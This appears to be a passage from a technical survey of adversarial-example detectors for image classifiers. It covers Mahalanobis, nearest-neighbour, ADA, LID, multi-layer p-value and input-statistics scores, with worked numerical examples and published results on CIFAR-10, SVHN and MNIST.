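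### Mahalanobis distance to the class means

Kernel density has to store every training vector, which for CIFAR-10 means 5,000 per class. In 2018 Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced them with one mean per class and one covariance matrix S for all classes together:

μ_c = (1/n_c) Σ hᵢ, over the training images of class c

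S = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − μ_c)(hᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ, over all training images, each with its own class mean

The abnormality score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

s(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

This distance divides each displacement by the usual spread in that direction. If clean vectors have a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 0.5 along another, a displacement of 3 adds 1 to the score along the first axis and 36 along the second. Squared Euclidean distance would add 9 in both cases.

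Lee and colleagues justified the shared covariance by a link to softmax. Suppose the vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and covariance S. Up to a constant, the log of the density is

−½ (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c) = −½ hᵀS⁻¹h + μ_cᵀS⁻¹h − ½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c

The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' theorem turns the densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in h, so the probabilities are exactly the softmax of a linear layer. Linear logits don't imply Gaussian features, since other distributions also produce them, and Lee and colleagues say only that a softmax network's features "might" be Gaussian. The Mahalanobis distance can add information to the softmax probabilities because it keeps the cancelled term, hᵀS⁻¹h.

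Sharing the covariance also makes it easier to estimate. Their ResNet has 512 penultimate values, so S has 131,328 distinct entries. The 5,000 training images of a single CIFAR-10 class would give a noisy estimate of that many numbers, and pooling the classes provides ten times the data.

To check the Gaussian model, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean by Mahalanobis distance. This matched the softmax layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. A two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the CIFAR-10 test vectors also showed ten clearly separate groups, although t-SNE can exaggerate gaps.

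The paper's main AUCs for adversarial inputs come from combining several layers. For the penultimate layer alone, it reports a related test that gave a CIFAR-10 network images of house numbers from SVHN, a different dataset. The Mahalanobis score had an AUC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for the classifier's highest probability. With thresholds set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the Mahalanobis score rejected 54.5% of the SVHN images and the highest probability rejected 32.5%. The SVHN images had not been altered to deceive the classifier, so adversarial inputs may well be harder to detect.

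### An example in two dimensions

In a made-up example, a network has two classes and two penultimate-layer outputs. The class means are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the covariance is the identity matrix, so Mahalanobis and Euclidean distances are the same. The classifier's boundary is the vertical line halfway between the means, where the first output equals 2.

For a two-dimensional Gaussian with this covariance, 5% of vectors have a squared distance above 5.99 from their own mean. With 5.99 as the threshold, the detector rejects only about 4% of clean inputs, because a few of those vectors lie close to the other mean. The classifier assigns all four points in the table to the second class.

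| h | Squared distance to (0, 0) | Squared distance to (4, 0) | Verdict | Probability of the second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 2) | 10.25 | 6.25 | rejected | 0.88 |
| (3.2, 1) | 11.24 | 1.64 | accepted | 0.99 |
| (2.1, 0) | 4.41 | 3.61 | accepted | 0.60 |
| (4, 6) | 52 | 36 | rejected | over 0.999 |

The probabilities are for a softmax layer that matches the Gaussian model, so the logit of the second class exceeds that of the first by 4h₁ − 8. This difference doesn't depend on the second value of h, so the classifier gives the second class a probability of nearly 1 at (4, 6), although clean inputs of either class are unlikely to produce values near that point.

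The detector accepts the point (3.2, 1) whether or not an attacker produced it. About 44% of the clean vectors in the second class lie farther from the class mean than this point does, so any distance threshold that rejected the point would also reject those vectors, an unacceptable false positive rate.

Detection also depends heavily on the gap between the groups. If the second mean were at (10, 0), an input just past the new boundary at h₁ = 5 would have a squared distance of about 25 from either mean, and the detector would reject it. To be accepted, an attack moving straight from one mean to the other would have to cover about 76% of the way instead of just over half. Attacks that move an input just past the boundary are easier to catch when the groups are compact relative to the gap between them.

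Under the Gaussian model, clean vectors rarely lie near their class mean when h has hundreds of values. With 512 values, the squared distance from the mean is typically about 512, and it is above about 566 for only 5% of clean vectors. A vector exactly at the mean would be extremely unusual, yet it gets the lowest possible abnormality score, so a small distance does not prove that an input is natural. Lee and colleagues produced images by minimising the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. The images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to that class.

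### Three places an attacked input can land

Feinman and colleagues divided adversarial inputs that lie off the manifold into three cases by their position relative to the group of the predicted class and the classification boundary.

- The input is far from the predicted class's group. The points (2.5, 2) and (4, 6) illustrate this case.
- The input is near the predicted class's group but far from the boundary, like (3.2, 1).
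- The input is near both the predicted class's group and the boundary, like (2.1, 0), which lies close to the true class's group as well.

The density score suits the first case but can miss the other two, because an input near the predicted class's group has many training vectors around it wherever the boundary is. Feinman and colleagues added a second signal, the classifier's uncertainty when random units are switched off (dropout), mainly to catch inputs near the boundary. Neither signal helps much with an input like (3.2, 1). Feinman and colleagues illustrate this case with a pocket of wrongly labelled space inside a class's group, and say that such an input would be very difficult to detect.

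When the attacker stops affects which case occurs. An attacker who seeks the smallest successful change tends to stop near the boundary, while one who wants a confident wrong answer continues into the second group. A detector tested only against the smallest successful changes may therefore look better than it would against an attacker willing to change the image a little more.

### Nearest neighbours

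A nearest-neighbour score uses the labels of the training vectors around h. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues, in *Adversarial image detection in deep neural networks*, find the k training images whose vectors are closest to h and compute the share that belongs to the class c that the network predicted:

share(x, c) = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[cᵢ = c] / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here cᵢ is the label of the ith nearest neighbour, and 1[cᵢ = c] equals 1 if cᵢ = c and 0 otherwise. The weights wᵢ can all be 1, or fall with rank (1/i) or with squared distance (1/d²). The abnormality score is one minus this share.

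Suppose the five nearest neighbours of an image are, in order, truck, car, truck, truck and frog. If the network predicts "truck", that label's share is 0.60 with equal weights and 0.69 with rank weights, so the abnormality score is 0.40 or 0.31. If it predicts "car", the shares are 0.20 and 0.22, and the score rises to 0.80 or 0.78. With equal weights, the score depends only on the neighbours' labels. With either weighting, an input very far from every training image still scores zero if its k nearest neighbours all carry the predicted label.

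Carrara and colleagues tested the score on OverFeat, an early ImageNet classifier, with k = 1,000. They attacked one correctly classified image from each of the 1,000 classes with FGSM and with L-BFGS, a slower method that searches for a very small perturbation. They measured detection accuracy at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, so chance is 50%. With the penultimate layer and equal weights, accuracy was 87.8% for FGSM and 77.0% for L-BFGS. With an earlier layer, after its dimensions were reduced, the accuracies were closer, at 83.4% for FGSM and 86.4% for L-BFGS.

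The difference between layers was much larger on a newer network, InceptionV3, where the attack took 20 small steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class. Vectors from the last block before the classification layer gave an accuracy of only 52% to 53%, barely better than guessing, while a block in the middle of the network reached 85.0%. Carrara and colleagues attributed this to current attacks steering the last layers but not all the earlier ones.

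Other results favour the penultimate layer. Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel proposed Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which looks up an input's neighbours at every layer and counts those whose labels differ from a candidate label, according to *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (2019). *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) cites a finding that this method detects attacks best with the penultimate layer alone, while Mahalanobis scores do best with all layers. The best choice of layers seems to depend on the score, the network and the attack.

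Attacks that make the network confuse similar classes are hard to detect at any layer. With vectors from OverFeat's earlier layer, the detector caught an attacked image of a bikini that the network classified as a pomegranate, which had almost no pomegranates among its neighbours. But it accepted an attacked image of a jeep classified as a pickup truck, where the share of pickup trucks among the neighbours was relatively high.

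### ADA: typical of the wrong class

Kernel density measures only how well h fits the predicted class. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, argued that this leaves out useful information. If the perturbation is small and a person still sees the original object, h may also fit the original class unusually well for an image that the network has assigned to another class. Their method, anomaly detection of attacks (ADA), combines this sign with poor fit to the predicted class in one score.

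ADA first fits a density f(h | c) to the penultimate-layer outputs of each class. For a new input with predicted class t, it takes the other class with the highest density at h, called u here, as its guess at the true class. It then calculates two pairs of probabilities. The first pair comes from the densities:

P_t = f(h | t) / (f(h | t) + f(h | u)) and P_u = 1 − P_t

The second pair, Q_t and Q_u, consists of the softmax probabilities of the same two classes, rescaled to add up to 1. The abnormality score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the pairs, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

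D = P_t log(P_t / Q_t) + P_u log(P_u / Q_u)

D is large when the densities make u plausible but the classifier gives it a probability near zero. At the point (2.1, 0) from the example, which the distance threshold accepts, the Gaussian densities give P_t = 0.60 and P_u = 0.40. D is then about 1.2 if the classifier assigns 99% probability to class t, and zero if it assigns 60%. At (3.2, 1), D is practically zero even with 99% assigned to class t, so ADA does no better on this point than the Mahalanobis score.

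ADA therefore relies on a mismatch between the classifier's confidence and the fitted densities. If the softmax layer matched the shared-covariance Gaussian model exactly, D would be zero for every input, clean or attacked. Miller and colleagues describe D as measuring how atypical the input is of its predicted class, but this holds only in a relative sense, because P depends only on the ratio of the two densities. In the example, (2.5, 2) and (2.5, 10) both give D = 0.19 at 99% confidence, although the second is so far from both means (a squared distance of more than 100 from the nearer one) that an absolute density or distance score would flag it.

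The choice of density also matters. Many networks replace negative values with zero in the penultimate layer, but a Gaussian kernel still assigns negative values some probability. Miller and colleagues tried mixtures of Gaussians. They also tried mixtures fitted to the logarithms of the values, which avoid this problem.

A refined version of ADA considers every possible true class instead of just one. It computes D for each class, weights it by the class's probability under the densities, and divides by the rate at which the classifier confuses that class with the predicted one on clean images. Suppose the classifier labels 8% of clean cat images and 0.1% of clean truck images as dogs. If it labels an input "dog", evidence that the input is really a truck counts 80 times as much as equally strong evidence that it is a cat, because the classifier could easily mistake a cat for a dog without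 an attack.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far compare the same two quantities in more recent work. They calculate the distance from an input's internal activations to a class's typical pattern, then subtract the distance to the nearest competing class. They use the result to create difficult training examples for their second network, but no longer use it once that network is in use.

### Results against detector-unaware attacks

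Feinman's and Miller's groups published the first results for these scores in 2017, mostly on attacks that targeted only the classifier. Attacks that also target the detector can be much more successful. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), for instance, the detection rate fell from 100% to 0% when the attacker also minimised the Mahalanobis distance used as the score, although the inputs were images altered heavily without changing the network's label.

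Feinman and colleagues attacked correctly classified test images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They used FGSM, a Carlini-Wagner attack, JSMA (which changes a few pixels by a large amount), and two versions of BIM, one that stopped when the label changed and one that continued well past that point. They also added random noise of similar size to clean images and counted the results as clean, so a detector that merely responded to noise would produce false alarms.

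Their reported AUCs of 85% to 93% are for a combined detector, a logistic regression on the density and dropout scores. The table shows its AUC for each attack.

| Dataset | FGSM | BIM, stopped early | BIM, continued | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.6% | 97.2% | 82.1% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.2% | 81.1% | 95.4% | 91.5% | 92.2% | 85.5% |
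| SVHN | 89.0% | 82.1% | 99.9% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 90.2% |

The paper calls the method "oblivious to the attack algorithm", but the logistic regression was trained on images attacked with the same methods as the test images. The density score alone, which needs no such examples, performed worse. Many of the perturbations were also large. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance was above 2 for every attack except the early-stopping BIM, more than four times the limit of 0.5 that RobustBench now uses.

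Miller and colleagues compared kernel density with ADA on FGSM attacks, using only the penultimate layer. On MNIST, they also added noise to the clean images, either in both training and testing or only in testing.

| Test | Kernel density | ADA with kernel density | ADA with Gaussian mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.5% | 97.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, noise in training and testing | 87.5% | 90.5% | 87.0% |
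| MNIST, noise only in testing | 78.3% | 92.0% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.7% | 82.9% | not reported |

When both methods used the same kernel density, comparing two classes helped a great deal on test images that were noisier than the training images, but made almost no difference on ordinary MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. Another table in the paper gives an AUC of 81.6% for what appears to be the same ADA detector on CIFAR-10, so the last row may not show a gain. The improvement on ordinary MNIST images came with the Gaussian mixtures, and ADA's stronger results on CIFAR-10 used several layers.

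Kernel density has performed poorly in other groups' tests. Carlini and Wagner found that it detected their attack on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues combined it with the classifier's highest probability and trained the combination on examples of the Carlini-Wagner attack. They obtained AUCs of 58.7% and 55.9% with two CIFAR-10 networks, whereas Feinman and colleagues had reported 92.2%.

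Studies also disagree on whether attacked images have lower densities than their originals. In Feinman's tests, 92.4% of the CIFAR-10 images attacked with the Carlini-Wagner method had a lower density. Miller and colleagues cite a result from Carlini and Wagner in which 80% had a higher density. The version of the attack may explain much of this difference. Feinman used one that minimises the number of changed pixels, with an average L2 distance of 2.70, whereas the version that minimises L2 distance makes far subtler changes. The networks were also different, and Feinman's classified only 82.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

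### Do attacked inputs really leave the group?

Su and colleagues trained two types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, bringing them close to neural collapse. They then attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD at 8/255, aiming each image at a chosen wrong class. The penultimate-layer outputs "leaped" from one group to another and pointed almost exactly towards the wrong class's mean. Carrara's failure on the last block of InceptionV3 is consistent with this result, because an input that has moved into another group has neighbours with the wrong label.

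These results count against the off-manifold assumption, at least at this layer and for targeted attacks, but they don't show that detection is impossible. Su compares directions, so an attacked vector could point the right way and still be unusually long or short. In a nearly collapsed network, the clean training vectors vary very little, so a deviation of a few degrees could be large by Mahalanobis distance. However, clean test images deviate more than training images, and the threshold has to allow for that.

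*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) raises a different doubt, about whether the class groups matter much. It replaced the separate class means with one overall mean and one overall covariance, so the score no longer used class labels. With a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and Carlini-Wagner attacks that the detector had not been tuned on, the AUC fell only from 85.7% to 81.2%. Leaving out the nine directions in which the vectors vary most raised it to 83.0%. Ten class means span at most nine dimensions, so those nine directions probably contain most of the separation between the classes. If so, much of what the detector picks up must lie in directions where clean vectors hardly vary and which the classifier makes little use of to tell the classes apart.

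## Scores that combine several layers

A detector that uses only the penultimate-layer output can miss evidence from earlier in the network. In tests by Carrara and colleagues on InceptionV3, a middle block worked far better than the last one. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced the Mahalanobis score, reports that the score often worked better on a DenseNet's earlier blocks than on its final features when the attack was DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, by contrast, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) computed a different score at 26 points in a CIFAR-10 network, and it began to separate attacked from clean images only in the fully connected layers near the end.

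In a simple chain of layers, two images that produce the same vector at one layer also produce the same vector at every later layer. Later layers therefore cannot restore the trace of an attack once it has completely disappeared, but they can make a remaining trace easier to measure. A perturbation of 8/255 changes the first layers' outputs very little compared with the ordinary differences between photographs, and later layers amplify the part of it that changes the label.

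Comparing layers can also reveal an attack when each layer's output looks normal on its own. Suppose an attack moves the penultimate-layer output for a truck image into the middle of the "frog" group. That output is typical of a frog, but the early layers' outputs still look like those of a truck.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Kernel density measures how close an input's neighbours are, while local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the input. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it. If they are spread evenly through a solid block, doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies the number by eight. In general, the number grows as the radius to the power m, where m is the dimension.

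To estimate m around an input x, take the distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_k to its k nearest neighbours and compute

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

For example, an input whose four nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has an LID of about 1.7. If the distances are 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8, the average distance is still 2.5, but the LID is about 8.5. Multiplying all the distances by ten would change neither result. An input far from all the data still gets a high LID, because its neighbours are all about equally distant.

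Ma and colleagues expected attacked images to have a high LID because of the off-manifold assumption. If an attack pushes an image off its surface, the nearest training images should come from several surfaces and together span more dimensions. This expectation has the same weaknesses as the assumption.

Their neighbourhoods were also not very local. To save time, they looked for neighbours in random batches of 100 clean images, with k = 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Such a batch holds about ten images of each class, so roughly half of the 20 neighbours must come from other classes. In a deep layer where each class forms a compact group, a clean image then has about ten very near neighbours and ten distant ones, which gives a low LID. An image between the groups has 20 neighbours at similar distances, which gives a high LID. Much of the score's success in deep layers may come from this effect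 rather than from the dimension of any surface.

The detector computes one LID per layer and feeds them all to a logistic regression. Its designers trained it on clean and attacked images and, like Feinman and colleagues, counted images with random noise as clean. As Raghuram and colleagues point out, putting a threshold on a logistic regression's output amounts to putting one on a weighted sum of its inputs. The abnormality score is therefore

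s(x) = w₁ · LID₁(x) + w₂ · LID₂(x) + …

with weights fitted on attacks. The table compares its AUCs on CIFAR-10 with those of Feinman's combination of kernel density and dropout, trained in the same way.

| Score | Fast gradient | BIM, stopped early | BIM, continued | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | 70.4% | 81.3% | 98.9% | 88.9% | 93.8% |
| LID at all layers | 82.4% | 82.5% | 99.8% | 95.9% | 98.9% |

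The high figure for Carlini-Wagner depends on an attack setting. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used Ma's own networks and code and obtained nearly the same AUC, 99.1%, when the attack stopped as soon as the label changed. They then raised the attack's margin to 20, which makes the network more confident in the wrong label. The AUC fell to 83.2% and the detection rate fell from 89% to 43%, even though they had retrained the detector on images attacked with that margin. They do not give the false positive rate at which they measured these detection rates. A plausible explanation for the drop is that the images attacked with the larger margin lie well inside the wrong class's group, where their neighbours look normal.

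Training on a mixture of five margins did not help. The detection rate stayed below 45% for every margin, including the low one that the detector had previously handled well. Lu and colleagues also made adversarial digits with a different network and transferred them. With their most aggressive attack, 98% of the images fooled the classifier, the detector caught 31%, and about 68% both got a wrong label and passed the detector.

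### A weighted sum of Mahalanobis distances

Lee and colleagues replaced the LID at each layer with the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, d_ℓ(x). Each layer has its own class means and its own shared covariance. A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each of its channels, so the method first averages each grid to a single number, which keeps the covariance matrix to a manageable size. The score is

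s(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ · d_ℓ(x)

where the weights α_ℓ again come from a logistic regression. A layer that doesn't help gets a weight near zero.

Before measuring each distance, the method shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces that distance. This is like an FGSM step with the sign reversed, because it makes the input look more normal. Lee and colleagues found that the shift helps separate normal inputs from abnormal ones. When they tested a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as foreign inputs, the penultimate layer alone rejected 54.5% of them at a 5% false positive rate. Using several layers raised this to 91.5%, the pixel shift alone to 92.3%, and both together to 96.4%. But they tuned the weights and the size of the shift on 1,000 images from each of the two datasets, so the improved detectors were tuned using examples of house numbers.

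For adversarial inputs, the weights were fitted on 10% of the test images and on versions of those images made with the attack being detected. The table gives the AUCs on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Score | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | LID | 98.2% | 99.7% | 85.1% | 80.1% |
| DenseNet | Mahalanobis | 99.9% | 99.8% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| ResNet | LID | 99.7% | 96.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% |
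| ResNet | Mahalanobis | 99.9% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% |

The Mahalanobis score beat LID in 23 of 24 comparisons across two networks, three datasets and four attacks, although some of the differences were tiny. The paper's introduction gives 95.8% as a detection rate at a 5% false positive rate, but the results list the same figure as an AUC, which is a weaker claim.

The sum can miss an attack because it adds up each layer's distance to the nearest class and ignores which class that was. An image that closely fits "truck" in the early layers and "frog" in the late ones has a small distance at every layer, so it gets a low score, even though the disagreement between layers is the clearest sign of the attack.

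### Combining layers through p-values

Raghuram and colleagues proposed a framework that takes the class into account and needs no adversarial images. It computes a statistic for each layer, converts the statistics to a common scale, and combines them into one score, which it compares with a threshold. Many earlier detectors follow the same scheme with different components.

Their own version starts with the k nearest neighbours of the input at each layer and counts how many belong to each class. Let kᵢ be the count for class i, and let πᵢ be the usual share of class i among the neighbours of clean images with the same predicted label. The statistic is

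T = Σᵢ kᵢ log( kᵢ / (k · πᵢ) )

T is zero when the counts match the usual shares exactly and grows as they diverge. Suppose clean images labelled "truck" typically have 80% trucks, 15% cars and 5% frogs among their neighbours. An input labelled "truck" whose ten neighbours are eight trucks, one car and one frog gets T = 0.29. An input with the same label whose neighbours are three trucks, one car and six frogs gets T = 11.6.

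A T of 11.6 may be extreme at one layer and ordinary at another, so the detector converts T into a p-value, the share of clean images with the same predicted label as the input whose T at that layer is at least as large. If 2% of those images reach 11.6, the p-value is 0.02. The p-values of clean inputs are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 at every layer, which makes them comparable across layers. The detector also repeats the calculation for each class the input might belong to, using clean images whose true label is that class.

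Fisher's method and the harmonic mean are two of the ways to combine p-values across layers. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values, which is equivalent to multiplying them. The harmonic mean method adds their reciprocals, so the smallest p-value dominates. For example, p-values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.01 at three layers have a product of 0.0020, and 0.10, 0.15 and 0.13 have about the same product, so Fisher's method gives both cases nearly the same score. Their harmonic means are 0.03 and 0.12, so the case with a single extreme layer looks much more suspicious under the harmonic mean method.

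If q_t is the combined p-value for the predicted class t and q_c the one for another class c, the score is

s(x) = log( max_{c ≠ t} q_c / q_t )

The ratio uses the same idea as ADA, that an attacked image is unusual for its predicted class but typical of some other class. If q_t is 0.01 and the best alternative class has a p-value of 0.4, the score is log(0.4/0.01) = log 40, or about 3.7. An input that fits no class can still get a moderate score, because both p-values are small. For foreign images, which belong to none of the network's classes, the framework uses −log q_t instead. On attacked images, the ratio did better than −log q_t in every comparison.

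Raghuram and colleagues tested whether the additional layers matter by comparing the full detector with versions that use only the end of the network. The table gives the area under the ROC curve up to a 20% false positive rate, rescaled so that a perfect detector scores 100%. The full detector uses eight sets of values for CIFAR-10 and six for SVHN, including the pixels.

| Dataset and attack | Logits only | Last two layers | Last three layers | All layers |
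|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD | 74.0% | 74.3% | 76.7% | 80.3% |
| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | 85.4% | 86.0% | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 76.4% | 76.5% | 76.6% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 93.7% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 93.8% |

On SVHN, the earlier layers add six or seven points. On CIFAR-10 they add little against PGD and nothing against Carlini-Wagner, so the value of using more layers depends on the network and the attack. The PGD attack used a budget of only 1/255. The attack settings were deliberately weak because smaller perturbations should be harder to detect, but the LID results suggest that this is not always true. A larger budget leaves more evidence in the pixels, but it also lets the attacker push the image further into the wrong class.

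The framework outperformed LID, the Mahalanobis sum and three other detectors in most tests. The Mahalanobis sum did well in some tests and failed in others, and LID did poorly in nearly all, although both were trained on adversarial images.

### Predicting late layers from early ones

Layer Regression, by Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, measures the disagreement between layers directly. It trains a small network g to predict the penultimate-layer output h(x) from v(x), a vector assembled from parts of several early layers' outputs. The abnormality score is the squared prediction error:

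s(x) = ‖g(v(x)) − h(x)‖²

Training uses only clean images. When an attack moves a truck into the "frog" group, the early layers hardly change, so g predicts a vector typical of trucks. The actual vector is typical of frogs, so the error is large. A distance to the nearest class mean cannot catch this case, because the actual vector is close to the frog mean.

The method works only if the attack moves h much further than it moves the prediction. Suppose the unsquared prediction error on the clean image is 3, the attack moves h by 10, and the prediction moves by 1. By the triangle inequality, the error on the attacked image is at least 10 − 1 − 3 = 6. If the attack moved h by only 5, the lower bound would be 1, which is less than the clean image's error of 3. Attacks that barely cross a boundary should therefore be harder to detect this way, particularly when the two classes lie close together.

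Choosing the early layers involves a compromise. The attack barely changes the first layer's output, but the output near the end of a deep network is hard to predict from it, so clean images have large errors too. A layer just before the penultimate one makes prediction easy, but the attack has already changed its output. For a ResNet-50, Mumcu and Yilmaz used parts of the outputs of the 5th, 8th and 13th convolutional layers. Designers who choose layers by comparing detection results on attacked images are using attacks for tuning, even if the training data is clean.

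Experiments tested an early version of Layer Regression on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, with six classifiers and seven attacks. It had an average AUC of 97.6%, compared with 82.9% for the best of seven rival defences. The comparison was not very demanding, because none of the rivals combined internal layers and five were originally image-cleaning methods. The researchers converted those five into detectors by checking whether the cleaning changed the label.

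The attacks also suited the method, since all seven are designed to raise the classifier's loss as far as possible within the budget and so tend to move h a long way. Feature squeezing's AUC of 0.6% on CIFAR-100, with a VGG19 network attacked by BIM, illustrates how far. Attacked images almost always changed less under simplification than clean ones did, so reversing the score would have given an AUC of 99.4%.

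Layer Regression takes little computation. It uses only vectors the classifier has already computed, so the only extra step is one pass through a small network, with no neighbours to look up and no training images to store. Mumcu and Yilmaz describe it as fast enough for real-time use, and apply it to video and audio as well as images. *A Few Large Shifts* also looks for inconsistencies between layers and aims for minimal extra computation.

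### Correlated layers, calibration and running time

Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent, but p-values from different layers are not, because each layer computes its output from the one before. In the extreme case, three layers always give the same p-value, and the detector counts the same evidence three times. A threshold set by the standard formula for a 5% false positive rate would then reject 12.3% of clean inputs.

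Raghuram and colleagues avoid this by setting the threshold on the combined scores of clean images, because those scores already reflect the correlation. In their tests, Fisher's method did slightly better than the harmonic mean, which tolerates dependent tests. Several similar late layers can still outweigh an early layer whose score differs from theirs. A logistic regression can learn to give redundant layers less weight, but it must be trained on attacked images.

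The framework also requires a lot of clean data that the classifier was not trained on. For CIFAR-10, it estimates a distribution for each of ten predicted classes and ten true classes at each of eight layers, or 160 in total. With 8,000 images, each distribution is based on about 800, so the framework cannot estimate p-values much below 1 in 800. It therefore gives the same p-value to a statistic slightly above every clean value and to one ten times larger.

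Running times vary widely. On one split of CIFAR-10, Raghuram and colleagues' detector took 2.7 minutes, the Mahalanobis sum 15 and LID 50. Their detector is fast partly because it compresses the layers first, for example from 65,536 values to 330. These times include both fitting and detection, and the Mahalanobis sum spends much of its time searching for the best pixel shift. Even after fitting, it requires a gradient calculation and another pass through part of the network for every layer it uses, which would considerably delay a system that must respond immediately.

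Adding layers to a combined score does not necessarily make evasion harder, because the attacker still has to satisfy only one condition, s(x′) < τ. Low values at some layers can offset a high value at another. A separate threshold at each layer would impose more conditions but also cause more false alarms. With eight independent layers and a 5% false positive rate at each, the detector would reject 34% of clean inputs. Keeping the overall rate at 5% would require lowering the rate at each layer to about 0.6%, which would make each condition easier to satisfy.

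Raghuram and colleagues tested this with an attack on their own detector. The attack counts neighbours from the true class and from the wrong class across all layers, replaces the counts with smooth approximations so that it can use gradient descent, and searches for a small perturbation that shifts the balance towards the wrong class. On MNIST, the version of the detector that uses Fisher's method got markedly worse as the perturbations grew. Another version, which checks whether the combination of layer statistics is unusual, did better than every other detector in that test, but the attack had been designed against the Fisher version.

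## Scores from the input itself

A detector can also compute its score from the input alone, without the classifier's weights, layers or outputs. Operators can therefore put such a detector in front of a purchased classifier whose internals they can't inspect, and they can use the same detector to protect several classifiers.

The drawback of scoring the input alone is that an image is adversarial only relative to a classifier. An altered image of a truck may fool one network and not another, but an input-only detector gives it the same score for both. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, point out that adversarial images often transfer between networks, which suggests that they share a property that doesn't depend on the classifier. Input-only detection relies on the assumption that this property is a statistical trace in the pixels.

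### Low-ranked principal components

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a few directions account for most of the variation and the last ones for almost none. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built a detector on those last directions. Let the training images have mean m and covariance matrix C = UΣUᵀ, where the columns of U are the directions and Σ holds the variance along each. The whitened image and its abnormality score are

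z = Σ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − m)

s(x) = variance of the entries z_k, …, z_n

For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel started at entry 2,500 of 3,072.

Whitening divides each displacement by the usual spread of clean images in that direction, as the Mahalanobis distance does. If an attack moves every pixel value up or down by 8/255 in a pattern that looks random, the image typically moves by about 0.031 along any one direction. That shift is negligible along the first direction if clean images have a standard deviation of 5 there, but it is about ten times the normal spread along one of the last directions if their standard deviation there is 0.003.

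The score separated FGSM images from clean ones perfectly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On MNIST, every FGSM image scored more than ten billion standard deviations above the clean average. Against an attack with many small steps, the AUC was 100% on MNIST, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Carlini and Wagner traced the MNIST result to the black borders of the digits. Each digit sits in the centre of a larger black square, so the outermost pixels are nearly always zero. The last 74 of the 784 principal components consist mostly of these pixels and together contribute less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Hendrycks and Gimpel had scored the entries from the 700th onwards, about 85 in all, so most of their score measured whether the border was black. An ordinary attack makes some border pixels slightly grey, and whitening magnifies that change by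 dividing it by a number close to zero.

An attacker could avoid this trace by leaving the border unchanged. Photographs have no such border, and when Carlini and Wagner ran their own attack on CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference in the components. The AUC of 92.8% suggests that cruder attacks do leave some trace there. In another CIFAR-10 experiment in the same paper, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed images by an average L2 distance of only 0.169, or about 0.003 per value, which is a tenth of 8/255.

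Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to evade their detector by adding a penalty for unusual variance to the attack. The attack found no adversarial digits and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner evaded the detector with a simpler method, changing only the first principal components.

### Natural-scene statistics

Researchers on image quality have long known that undistorted photographs share certain regularities, whatever they depict. One common measurement subtracts from each pixel value I the average μ of its small neighbourhood and divides by the neighbourhood's standard deviation σ:

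v = (I − μ) / (σ + c)

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In clean photographs, the values v follow a bell-shaped distribution, and neighbouring values tend to be alike. A detector can fit a few numbers to the distribution and to the products of neighbouring values, and use their distance from those of clean photographs as the abnormality score.

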